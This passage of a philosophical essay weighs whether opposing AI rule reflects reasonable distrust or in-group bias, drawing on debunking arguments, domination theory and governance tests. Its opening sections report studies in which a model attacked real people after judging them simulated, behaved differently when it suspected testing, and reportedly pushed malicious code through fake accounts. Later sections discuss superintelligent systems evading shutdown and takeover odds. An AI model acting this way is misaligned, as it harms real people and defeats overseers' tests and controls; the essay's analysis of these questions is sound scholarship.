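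Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in this one.

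A suspicion of being tested can therefore make an AI behave worse as well as better. This makes a failed test weaker evidence that the AI would harm real people, since an AI that would never do so might still attack someone it sincerely believed was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the AI's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, given how poor the model's justifications were. An AI government that could convince itself that its citizens weren't real would be dangerous even if it wished nobody harm.

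Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that two expert organisations, AISI and the model's developer, Anthropic, disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should raise people's confidence in these models considerably if the reason is training, as a pass does in the first row of the table, but hardly at all if the reason is awareness.

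### Observations that would separate distrust from fear

Reasonable distrust and fear of outsiders both lead people to refuse AI rule today, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal its cause. The two motives should respond differently when circumstances change.

| Change | Reasonable distrust | Fear of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People can verify the AI's aims better | Falls | Stays about the same |
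| The ruler is a human whose aims are just as hard to verify | Stays about the same | Falls sharply |
| The AI looks or sounds stranger, with the same evidence about its aims | Stays about the same | Rises |
| The AI becomes familiar, with no new evidence about its aims | Stays about the same | Falls |

The first row matches UK AISI's view of trust. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues that as AI systems take on longer and more independent tasks, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust them.

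In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson writes that people who are frightened enough care little how unlikely the danger is or how much warning they would get, because any chance feels too high. Another test would be to tell ordinary opponents of AI rule that the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 30 percent. If Hanson's description fits them, the figure should make little difference to their answers.

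Some existing experiments bear indirectly on these predictions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which an AI was described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous increased the perceived threat from AI more than describing it as sentient did. This fits the explanation from reasonable distrust, because an AI that governs itself is harder for people to control. But earlier research cited in the paper found that describing a robot as autonomous also made people feel it threatened human identity and uniqueness, which seems closer to group loyalty. Describing the AI as autonomous had no effect on the policies that participants favoured.

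They also cite a finding that people are more frightened by an AI that can both think and feel than by one that can do only one of these. This is harder to explain by fear of the strange, because an AI with both abilities is more like a human and should be less frightening to someone with that fear.

Surveys provide a rough version of the last row. In 2021, 69 percent of American adults surveyed expected AI to harm people in the United States, and the perception that AI would do harm had increased by 2023, as AI systems became more familiar. The Sentience Institute's surveys found that moral concern for AI systems also rose over this period. Fear of outsiders does not easily explain why people would become more worried about AI and more concerned for its welfare at the same time. However, AI systems also became much more capable in those two years, and news coverage of them changed, so the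 surveys don't isolate the effect of familiarity.

AI is presumably least strange to experts who have worked on it for years, so their views are a further clue. Christiano ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His case shows that people can still distrust AI after years of working on it, but other experts worry much less, and people who already feared AI may have been more likely to go into safety work.

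Cammarata's result accidentally provided a small test of the first row. An OpenAI employee joked that the news was good enough to make Yudkowsky lower his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. thezvi interpreted Yudkowsky's response as lowering it slightly. A small reduction seems about right for a preliminary advance, and someone driven by instinct would have had no reason to make one.

The experiments on machines that decide about surgery or parole come closer to the question of who should decide, but neither they nor Pauketat and colleagues varied how well people could verify a machine's aims. The surgery experiment varied success rates, but these don't show what a machine would do if nobody could switch it off.

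A direct test would describe a ruler whom nobody could remove and independently vary whether the ruler was human or AI, how well investigators could establish its aims, and how strange it seemed. If support depended only on how well its aims could be established, reasonable distrust would be the better explanation. If a well-verified AI with an eerie voice got less support than an unverified human, fear would be the better explanation.

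Most results would fall between these and would need careful interpretation. If people trusted an unverified human more than an unverified AI, that would not prove prejudice. Even before anyone tests a particular human, people know roughly what humans want, how they lie and when they lose their nerve. They know less about AI systems, so they might reasonably start with less confidence in them.

Strangeness can also justify caution. Hanson accepts that people usually find it harder to predict and rely on what they understand less well. People have reason to be cautious about an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow, but not about an AI just because its voice is eerie. The experiment should therefore vary the AI's voice or appearance and keep its reasoning the same.

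### How both causes can operate together

A person may have both good reasons to distrust an AI and an irrational fear of it. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.7 that the AI is aligned, but her fear lowers her confidence to 0.4. She then sees the AI pass a test that an aligned AI would always pass and a misaligned AI would pass with probability 0.10. Her confidence rises to about 0.87, compared with 0.96 for someone without the fear, so the test result has removed most of the difference between them.

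If a misaligned AI would pass with probability 0.95, her confidence after the test is about 0.41, compared with 0.71 for the other person, so the difference between them is as large as it was before. Poor verification gives people a good reason to be cautious, but also leaves their prejudices almost uncorrected. A critic and a defender could both be right about her, because someone without any fear might also refuse at 0.71 but would need much less further evidence to change their mind.

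The same is true of prejudices in favour of AI. An enthusiast who starts at 0.95 because he finds AI systems charming will also stay close to 0.95.

Fear could affect the other numbers as well. A frightened person may assume without evidence that a misaligned AI would recognise every test, so no pass can reassure her. She reasons correctly from that assumption, so she looks just like a careful sceptic until she is shown evidence that the AI failed to recognise a test. A careful sceptic would respond to that evidence by lowering the estimated chance that a misaligned AI would recognise a test.

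### Whether the demand for verification is a double standard

Hanson points out that people strongly control, test and monitor AI systems. A supporter of AI rule could add that nobody examines human rulers nearly as closely. No country puts a future prime minister through thousands of staged crises, reads her private reasoning or inspects her brain for signs of deceit. Future humans get no examination, yet Hanson observes that people generally expect and accept that their biological descendants will become powerful and very different from them. Demanding verification only from AI systems looks like partiality towards humans.

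Part of the answer is that many tests can still provide little evidence, as the example of the 56 passes showed. But the same is true of tests for humans, so human rulers have no advantage in this respect. An election campaign, for example, is a test that every candidate recognises, and many have behaved well until they won.

People do not have to verify most human governments as thoroughly as an AI ruler, because they can correct their mistakes. If voters misjudge a candidate, they can remove her at the next election, and a higher court can overturn a lower court's error. Voters can therefore accept a prime minister they are only 70 percent confident in. AI rule removes the means of correcting a mistake, so people need to be much more confident before they accept it.

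This answer does not justify human rule as such, because the verification argument also counts against a human dictator whom nobody can remove. If people had to choose between that dictator and an irremovable AI whose aims they had verified better, the argument would favour the AI. A defender of human rule who would still choose the dictator needs another reason, and loyalty to humans becomes a plausible explanation of her preference.

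Future humans differ from AI rulers because no generation has to rule forever. Each generation grows up among people who can still restrain it, takes over gradually, and then dies. Ensuring that no unverified humans ever hold power would also require people to stop having children, whereas humanity can refuse AI rule and carry on. The comparison is harder to dismiss if a future generation could use technology to make its own values permanent, which someone who relies on the verification argument should also oppose.

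Hanson adds that people have not seen AI systems develop or express substantially hostile intentions towards them. The attacks in AISI's tests make this less reassuring. Mythos 5 may not have been hostile, since it often reasoned that its targets did not exist, but the targets were real people and it acted against them. It still doesn't follow that AI systems are more dangerous than human rulers, who have often been deliberately cruel.

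### Why the argument supports only a conditional preference

If people refuse AI rule only because they cannot verify an AI's alignment, they should accept it once they can. The argument therefore does not support a final preference for human rule, and its supporters hold a view quite close to that of cautious advocates of handoff, such as Bentham's Bulldog. A critic of that preference could say that she concedes this cautious position and never meant to debunk it.

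She would be conceding a lot, though, because this may be the only position many opponents of AI rule hold. Someone who has only heard of AI systems whose alignment nobody could verify has had no occasion to find out whether they would still object to a system whose alignment had been verified.

It is also unclear what would satisfy the condition. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a future in which researchers have solved interpretability, and something like a near-perfect brain scan constantly checks that an AI isn't deceiving anyone. Such a scan would be excellent protection under human rule, but under AI rule, humans might see from it that their rulers had begun to deceive them and be unable to do anything about it.

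People would therefore have to rely on a scan made before the handoff. The scan would need to show that the AI's aims were good and would stay good, even though Hanson himself expects the values of AI systems to keep changing. Interpretability research may never be able to show that. If so, a person who would accept AI rule only once its alignment was verified would in practice oppose it permanently.

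A critic may suspect that such a condition is an excuse, and that she would refuse whatever the scan showed. She can answer by saying in advance what evidence would change her mind, or at least make her noticeably more confident. If researchers then produce that evidence and she asks for something else without pointing to any flaw in it, the critic has good evidence that verification was never her real concern.

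### Doubts that survive a stipulation

The story stipulates that the imaginary country's AI systems are well aligned, which is meant to remove the problem of verification. A reader who still rejects AI rule there seems either to prefer human rule for its own sake or to be biased. But she may still have some of her ordinary doubt about whether the systems are aligned, even if she says she accepts the stipulation.

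Even a little doubt can change the answer. Suppose that rule by a well-aligned AI would be better than human rule by 10 units, and rule by a misaligned one worse by 100. A reader who fully accepts the stipulation should expect a gain of 10. A reader who leaves a 10 percent chance that something is wrong should expect

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1,

and she should refuse. These two readers have the same values, and neither has a final preference for human rule.

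Such doubt is understandable. In real life, people hear that an AI is well aligned from a company, a government or the AI itself, any of which might be mistaken or lying. A misaligned AI would also have an incentive to make people believe it was aligned, and aspiring autocrats have described themselves as benevolent. A habit of discounting such assurances serves people well, and they may be unable to suspend it when a philosopher asks them to assume that an AI is well aligned.

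Participants in the surgery experiment who chose the doctor over the machine with the higher success rate may have had the same habit, and a success rate is much easier to believe than a promise of permanent good government.

Respondents who refuse AI rule in the imaginary country may not have accepted the evidence in the story, and may still fear that AI rule would go badly. Their refusals therefore don't show that human rule is worth wanting for its own sake, as a defender might argue, or that people cling to it whatever the evidence, as a critic might.

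Researchers could look for this doubt by asking people, after they choose, how likely the AI systems in the story would be to remain good. They could then separately examine the choices of those who said this was certain.

A story set in the past would leave less room for doubt. It could describe a country that AI systems governed for three centuries, until everyone moved away for unrelated reasons, and state that its people lived well and the systems never abused their power. Because the systems' rule is already over, a reader who still thinks the people lacked something important is probably not just worried about what the systems might do.

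## Whether the origin of a value counts against it

Some readers will still think that people governed well by AI systems for three centuries lacked something important. Suppose one of them has a final preference for human rule, and psychologists trace it entirely to in-group loyalty. She accepts their explanation but says it makes no difference, because she never claimed to have discovered a fact about government. She wants humans to govern themselves, much as a football supporter wants his team to win.

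A football supporter follows Leeds because his father took him to their matches, and he would have followed Everton if he had grown up in Liverpool. The origin of his loyalty is about as off-track as a process can be, but he has made no mistake, because he does not think Leeds deserves to win more than other teams do. If his loyalty convinced him that Leeds would win on Saturday, he would be making a mistake, because that is a belief about a fact, and he should trust it less once he sees where it came from.

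This suggests that debunking arguments work against beliefs but not against values. But few people treat human rule as lightly as football. Many who want it for its own sake also believe that it is good, and that anyone who would trade it for better courts has failed to see something. A critic can ask what causes that belief, but whether the answer matters depends on what would make the belief true.

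### Objectivism and the epistemic premise

If objectivism about value is right, whether human rule is worth wanting for its own sake doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, and people's feelings about it can be mistaken. Anti-objectivists think that things are valuable because of what people ultimately care about, so there is no independent fact that someone's deepest concerns could get wrong. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments about values have force only against objectivists.

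Kahane's example is Bernard Williams, who rejected objectivism. The psychologist Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that evolution gave people a horror of killing at close quarters, and they therefore put little trust in the intuition that it is wrong to push one man in front of a trolley to save five. Kahane thinks this argument gives Williams no reason to change his mind. A critic might also tell Williams that only loyalty made him side with humans against the benevolent aliens in his story. That need not trouble him either, since he had said much the same himself.

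Kahane points out an odd consequence. Suppose two sisters have the same upbringing and the same feelings about human rule, but only one is an objectivist. After reading the psychologists' report, the objectivist may have to give up her belief that human rule is good in itself, while her sister can keep hers. If the objectivist later abandoned objectivism, she could return to the belief. It is hard to accept that anyone's politics should depend so heavily on such an abstract question. Defenders of human rule who reject objectivism also need a better reason for doing so than that it protects their view.

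### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Nearly everyone, for example, thinks they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and our considered moral views would probably be different too. Street asks how this influence relates to the objective truth about value, if there is one. She thinks an objectivist can give only two answers, and that both fail.

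An objectivist might say that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to the objective truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. By the same reasoning, most of our values are probably wrong. The objectivist can reply that people also reflect on their values, which might correct them. But Street argues that people can assess a value only by relying on other values. If natural selection has distorted nearly all of them, people who reflect are judging distorted values by other distorted values.

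Alternatively, the objectivist might say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but nothing comparable happens to one that fails to notice an objective value. A simpler explanation is that ancestors who felt they ought to care for their young did so, and left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. The hypothesis also cannot explain tendencies that many people have come to reject, such as Street's example of treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

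If both answers fail, objectivists seem forced to conclude that hardly any of our values are justified. The philosopher Richard Joyce accepts this conclusion for morality, and suggests that people might keep their moral beliefs as useful fictions. Street finds such scepticism implausible and rejects objectivism instead. In the version of anti-objectivism she uses as an illustration, people start with many values that come from evolution, culture and other causes. What is valuable for a person depends on which of these values they would still hold after examining each in light of the others.

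On this view people can still be wrong about what is valuable, but a value's origin alone does not make them wrong. Breaking a leg really is bad, even though we think so because ancestors who minded broken bones left more descendants. A final preference for human rule that survived the examination would be just as secure, whether it evolved or whether, as Wilks and Caviola suspect, people learn from their society to put humans first.

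However, Street also uses favouritism towards one's own group to show how someone can be mistaken. On the view she describes, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would stop thinking so after reflection. A critic who attributes the preference for human rule to in-group loyalty therefore compares it to a value Street expects many people to give up.

Objectivists have several replies. According to Hopster, some deny that our values could have been almost anything, which makes it less surprising if they are roughly right. Others propose a third factor that explains both why certain values helped our ancestors and why those values are correct. If moral reasoning can work like mathematics, as FitzPatrick suggests, reflection is less contaminated than Street supposes. Berker (2014) argues that we can learn little about the ultimate grounds of value from the evolutionary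 origins of our judgements. Anyone who defends human rule by relying on Street therefore relies on a very contested theory.

### Sour grapes

Even if Street is right, a critic can still object to where a value came from. People often do this without any theory of objective value.

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by unknowingly adjusting their wants to what they can get. The fox is wrong about the grapes, but he would have made no factual mistake if he had simply stopped wanting them. If he had stopped because he expected to go without, his indifference would still be a poor reason to deny him grapes, although someone who aimed only to satisfy wants would see no harm in doing so. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train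 themselves to want less, as some Stoics and Buddhists do.

The preference for human rule does not obviously fit this pattern, since hardly anyone has longed for AI rule and then given up hope. But people have wanted wise and just rulers at least since Plato, and have seldom had them for long. They may have consoled themselves by thinking it nobler to make their own mistakes than to live under a perfect government. If so, the final preference for human rule is partly sour grapes. Loss aversion would not explain it, because people would be belittling something they never had.

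Someone who suspects that her preference for human rule is sour grapes can ask whether she would feel differently if wise and just rulers were available. If she would want them at once, she has reason to doubt that she ever valued human rule for its own sake. This is hard to find out in practice, because nobody can yet show her an AI that is certain to rule well. Adaptation would also make it hard to judge AI rule by how content people were under it, because people who could not end it would have a strong incentive to come to like it.

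### Manipulation and false beliefs

Suppose a woman learns that her horror of AI rule came from a secret campaign. Officials who would have lost their jobs paid for films and school lessons that made AI rule seem disgusting. She will probably be angry, and she has good reason to reconsider, whether or not objective values exist.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) discusses a similar suspicion about morality as a whole. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville described virtue, perhaps ironically, as something politicians invented to keep people in line. Korsgaard thinks this could be a reasonable explanation of how morality came about, and that an invention can be real. But people who believed the explanation would not stay committed to morality, since few would give up what they most want just because a politician found it convenient.

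Other people have shaped nearly all of our values. Schools deliberately teach children to respect elections before they can judge for themselves. Queloz (2022) argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that no purely technical difference separates education from brainwashing, and that people have to draw the line using their other values. They might ask, for example, whether the teachers are open about what they are doing or whether pupils may disagree. A critic cannot discredit the preference for human rule just by pointing out that people learned it at school.

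Evolution also differs from the officials in that it has no purposes. The woman is angry partly because the officials used her for their own purposes, and she would have no such grievance if she had learned instead that her preference evolved. Street's comparison between natural selection and a stage hypnotist is therefore more convincing for beliefs than for values.

A value can also depend on a false belief. A man who treasures a watch because he thinks it belonged to his grandfather will probably stop treasuring it if he learns that his cousin bought it last year. Similarly, someone might treasure human rule because she thinks of it as humanity governing itself. If she reads more history, she will learn that most people who have ever lived had no say in who ruled them. She then has to decide whether she values self-government, which human rule often fails to provide, or only wants her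 rulers to be human.

Another person might want human rule because he is sure that no machine could care about anyone. If he came to think that some machines could, he would have to ask what reason he still had to prefer human rule. A critic can raise these doubts with ordinary facts alone, but the doubts affect only people whose preference depends on such a belief.

### Reflective endorsement

The woman in the secret campaign can ask herself whether she still wants human rule now that she knows why she came to want it. Philosophers call this approach reflective endorsement. As Korsgaard describes it, a philosopher first explains what in human nature gives us our moral attitudes, then asks whether, all things considered, we have reason to accept or reject them. The reasons are practical, so the question is whether morality is good for us rather than whether moral claims are true. Korsgaard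 finds this approach in Hume, Mill and Williams, although her own view is closer to Kant's.

The test, when applied to one person, is whether she would keep a value after learning where it came from, so two people with the same preference can get different results.

Ruth has always felt that only humans should rule, but she can't say why. She reads about Tajfel's schoolboys, who favoured strangers for liking the same painter, and recognises the feeling. It gets stronger when she thinks of AI systems as "them", and nearly disappears when she imagines one with her own accent and sense of humour. She has spent years on hiring committees trying not to favour candidates who remind her of herself, and she cares more about that kind of fairness than about human rule. Since she can find nothing else behind her preference, she drops it. She may still refuse AI rule because nobody can verify that the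 AI is aligned, but she no longer wants human rule for its own sake.

Martin reads the same studies and agrees that they describe him too. But he has known for years why he loves his children. Ancestors who neglected their young left fewer descendants, and if the hospital had sent him home with a different baby, he would love that child just as much. Knowing this has not made him love his children less. He never believed they were better than other children, so the explanation does not undermine any belief of his. He sees his preference for humans governing themselves the same way. He keeps it because he has looked for a false belief behind it, and for anyone who might have manipulated him into it, and found neither.

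In-group loyalty caused both preferences, so a critic could not have predicted from the cause alone which would survive. On the view Street describes, Ruth and Martin could both be right, because they started with different values. The critic can do no more about a final preference than give people the facts and ask them to reflect.

The test is less clear than these cases make it look, because it depends on how much reflection is enough. People can endorse almost anything after a moment's thought, including preferences that contradict one another, but nobody would ever finish reflecting if they first had to know everything relevant. A thorough manipulator could also defeat the test. If the officials had taught the woman to admire them as well as to dread AI rule, she might feel grateful when she learned what they had done.

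A critic could say that evolution has done something similar to Martin by giving him both his loyalty and the values he used to approve of it. But Ruth's sense of fairness also has a history. If people have no standard outside their own values, as anti-objectivists believe, her judgement is no purer than his. An objectivist could still think that one of them is right.

### Origins that support a value

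Learning where a value came from can also make people more confident in it. Queloz uses "genealogy" for any story about how a concept, value or institution could have developed. Some genealogies are actual history. Others describe an imaginary, simplified community, just as physicists begin with an ideal gas whose particles lack some properties of real ones. Queloz (2024), in *Précis*, calls one method of this kind pragmatic genealogy. It is a way to find out what an idea does for people by asking what might have driven them to adopt it.

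The British philosopher Edward Craig used such a story to explain the concept of knowledge. Nobody in a small community can find out everything she needs to know on her own, such as where there is water or whether a predator is near. People have to rely on one another, so they need a way to pick out good informants. Craig thought that the concept of knowledge meets this need. Someone who learns this has no reason to stop using the concept, and may respect it more.

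Williams told a related story about truth, which Queloz also discusses. If people told the truth only when it suited them, everyone would have much less reliable information. A community therefore does better if its members value truth for its own sake. Valuing truth this way serves a practical need, but only because people don't treat truth as a mere means. If a final preference for human rule works the same way, finding a practical need behind it would not show that people don't really want human rule for its own sake.

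No one seems to have written a genealogy of this kind about AI rule, but we can sketch one for the demand for accountable rulers. People who live together have to settle quarrels and share wells, so they let a few people decide for the rest. Those few soon know more about their own conduct than anyone else does, and they can favour themselves. The others need a way to make them explain their decisions, and to remove them if the explanations are bad.

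If people demanded accountability only from rulers they already suspected, a dishonest ruler would only have to seem honest until it was too late. They are safer if they demand it from every ruler, including those they trust, and if a refusal outrages them before they have worked out how it might harm them. Their grandchildren may simply believe that nobody should hold power without answering for it.

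This history is invented. A reviewer of Queloz's book *The Practical Origins of Ideas* contrasts such fictional, mostly reassuring stories with Nietzsche's insistence on "real history". Real history is less flattering here too, since the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 were largely protecting their own property and privileges. Queloz thinks that low motives discredit a value only for people who expected it to have a noble origin. But the invented history can at most give people a reason to keep demanding accountable rulers, and cannot show why anyone actually demands them.

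That reason is stronger for some people than for others. Queloz says that a genealogy of this kind supports a value only for people who care about the need behind it. Almost everyone wants protection from bad rulers, so the sketch should persuade most people in the real world. It should be less persuasive to the citizens of the imaginary country, because their rulers are good by stipulation. They might still value accountability, just as an honest person still values truth when a lie would do no harm.

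Like the argument from verification, the sketch counts against a human dictator as much as against AI rule. Some arrangement other than removable rulers might meet the same need. Queloz describes a proposal by the philosopher Damian Cueni about international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which cannot easily be democratic as a country can. Cueni suggests working out what democracy and the separation of powers achieve within a country, then finding other ways to achieve the same things between countries. A supporter of AI rule could similarly propose that rival AI systems hold one another to account. She would have to show that this protects ordinary people as effectively as the power to remove their rulers does.

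### Values that bind other people

Martin would not need to defend his preference if it affected only him. If he moved to a village that kept AI systems out of its council, people elsewhere would have little to complain about. But a country has one government, so if Martin gets his way, his neighbours will live under human rule too. Some of them would rather have AI rule, and Martin's love of humanity gives them no more reason to accept human rule than a father's love for his daughter gives patients to accept her as their surgeon when a better one is available.

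Street imagines two communities that call different things good because they value different things. She argues that if each community's own attitudes settle what it means by "good", neither can properly accuse the other of a mistake. Martin can escape the debunking argument by rejecting objectivism in this way, but he then cannot tell his neighbours that they are wrong to want AI rule. In later work, Street accepted that a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun, though his victims would still have every reason to stop him.

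Supporters of AI rule need a defence for the same reason, since they would be imposing it on Martin permanently. But AI systems may also have interests, and they would have to live under human rule without sharing Martin's species or, presumably, his loyalty. The demand for accountable rulers is a better basis for a defence than loyalty, because Martin's neighbours need accountable rulers too. An AI system with interests would also need them, but it might have no way to hold human rulers to account.

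## Political arguments for self-rule and whether debunking reaches them

Someone whose opposition to AI rule began as tribal feeling may still be right to oppose it, if an argument that doesn't depend on that feeling supports the same conclusion. Political thinkers have made several arguments against rulers whom nobody can remove, mostly with kings, experts and dictators in mind.

Amodei used one of the political arguments for self-rule in his post of November 2026, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it leads to better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

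People usually object that autocrats govern badly and that even an excellent autocrat has no right to rule. The first objection may not hold for well-aligned AI systems, and only the second applies in the imaginary country. Amodei asserts the second in the post without much defence, but the philosophers Robert Sparrow and David Estlund offer reasons for it.

### Domination by a benevolent AI

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once remarked that intelligent machines might, if we are lucky, decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in four steps:

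1. People should want freedom.
2. Nobody is free under a dominating power, so people should want to avoid domination.
3. A superintelligence would dominate people even if it was friendly.
4. Therefore, people should hope that no such superintelligence ever exists.

A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere in their choices without being answerable to them, even if it never interferes. Sparrow takes the idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. In one of Pettit's examples, a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

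On this view, a dictator who interferes only for people's own good still dominates them. Sparrow thinks people wouldn't be free even under a friendly AI that asked them what they wanted and then did it, because citizens are free only if they can check their government when it fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. He doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow's conclusion extends well beyond AI rule, because it implies that a superintelligence that held no office but could seize power at will would already dominate everyone. Anyone who uses his argument to defend a human parliament with superintelligent advisers therefore has to explain how the parliament would keep control of them.

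Luck points out that the argument works equally well against God, who could also interfere in people's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who hopes that a good God exists must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first and wanting as much freedom as possible while someone can still step in for the right reasons. He imagines that humans become decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops them is clearly better.

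The example shows that non-domination can be outweighed. But it justifies only a power to stop people from attacking others, which is much narrower than a power to decide how they live among themselves. Luck also mentions parents, who dominate their children and should, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children. Parents' rule ends when their children grow up, whereas people under AI rule would never reach an age at which they could take over. Luck isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

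Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination from "disenfranchisement", which is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He counts power over someone as domination only if it is illegitimate, so a basketball coach who decides how her players train, with their consent and for their benefit, does not dominate them. A human dictator who ruled the world would dominate everyone else but would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. Few of the dictator's subjects would take much comfort in that. Those who do think it matters that the ruler is human are relying on something other than domination, and loyalty to the species is an obvious candidate.

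### Knowing best and being the boss

One can accept that an AI system knows best how to govern and still ask why this entitles it to rule. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

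Estlund uses religion to show why expertise alone does not justify political power. He thinks that a justification for such power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including many mistaken ones, though it need not be acceptable to Nazis. Even if Catholicism were true and the pope knew what laws God wants, atheists' doubts would block his claim to rule them, because those doubts are neither crazy nor vicious.

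In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this to proposals to give economists or graduates more power. He suggested that educated people might share some trait that narrows their moral vision, and that researchers might not yet know to look for it. He didn't claim that they do, since his argument required only that a reasonable citizen could worry about it. The same worry is at least as reasonable about AI systems, since a handful of companies train them in similar ways and might give them all the same blind spot.

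The economist Bryan Caplan answered Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspected that Estlund's standard came close to assuming democracy from the start. This is a fair worry, because the standard depends heavily on which views count as reasonable, and Estlund admits that he would have to do more to define them. But Caplan's reason only works if someone can establish who knows best, and the people who would have to obey disagree about that.

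Estlund also cares about whether decisions are good. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could replace elections with a coin toss, which gives everyone an equal chance. He thinks democratic laws have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, much as a jury's verdict deserves respect because trials are fairly good at finding the guilty. He allows that other procedures might be more accurate, but he thinks democracy only has to be the most accurate of those that reasonable people can accept.

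Estlund's argument therefore seems to support a conditional preference for human rule. If some AI system became so obviously superior that no reasonable person could doubt it, this objection to its rule would be much weaker. Estlund suspects that no ranking of some as knowing better than everyone else will ever be generally acceptable, but he was thinking of rankings that put some citizens above others. People might find it less insulting to hear that an AI system governs better than all of them.

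Doubts about a ruler's authority can have practical effects whether or not they are reasonable. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats a power as legitimate if the governed believe it is rightful, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media let far more people speak in public, yet many of them still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Such doubts are a good reason to expect trouble under AI rule, but they don't defend the preference for human rule against debunking, because people who rejected AI rule out of pure prejudice would cause the same trouble.

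### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more modest arrangement than AI rule, in which a superintelligent system gets one limited job, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Human institutions run everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly renew its mandate, so humans still formally rule. Rost assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, so the problems he finds aren't problems of alignment.

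He applies six tests, and the system fails four of them because of the gap in ability, not because of a particular design.

| Test | Main problem | Can it be solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the reasons for decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Humans can't effectively contest decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Limits on scope | The system does most things better, so its job keeps growing | Perhaps, with better institutions |
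| Resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Perhaps, with several systems that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge the system's performance | Perhaps, with technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | The system could get around its constraints | Perhaps, with technical progress |

Rost traces most of these problems to the assumption, which political theorists have never had to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Every check on a superintelligence depends on the overseers being able to evaluate its work, which they cannot do, so the checks tend to fail together.

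Better tools for reading an AI's internal activity would help if its reasoning were merely hidden, but not if people could see all of it and still not understand it. Rost expects the second problem, because a system that reasoned only in ways humans can follow would lose much of its advantage.

The limits on the system's job could disappear without anyone breaking a rule. A parliament pleased with the system's treaty checks might vote democratically to add pandemics to its job, and later banking. After enough of these votes, parliament might still have the legal power to dissolve the system but be unable to use it in practice.

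Rost considers the objection that his tests rig the result, since they come from democratic and republican theory and he applies them to a system that, by definition, out-thinks every citizen. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are the right tests. Someone who cares only about outcomes would drop several of them. Rost considers this the strongest defence of AI government, and answers that people would still need an independent way to measure the outcomes, but the system would understand the measures better than they did and could influence those measures. That is a serious problem for any real country, but not for the imaginary one, where the outcomes are given as part of the story.

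### The case for handoff

Bentham's Bulldog argued in June 2026 that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to. He expects such systems to be more virtuous, more competent and faster than people.

He thinks humans have each virtue only to a limited degree because they evolved through a process indifferent to morality. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so he sees no similar limit on how compassionate or honourable they could become. He suspects he would already prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

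Competence matters because the decisions ahead may be extremely hard. His examples include dividing up the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and guarding against technologies that would let a small group threaten a whole civilisation. If AI makes technology advance very quickly, some of these decisions may be needed faster than any human can make them.

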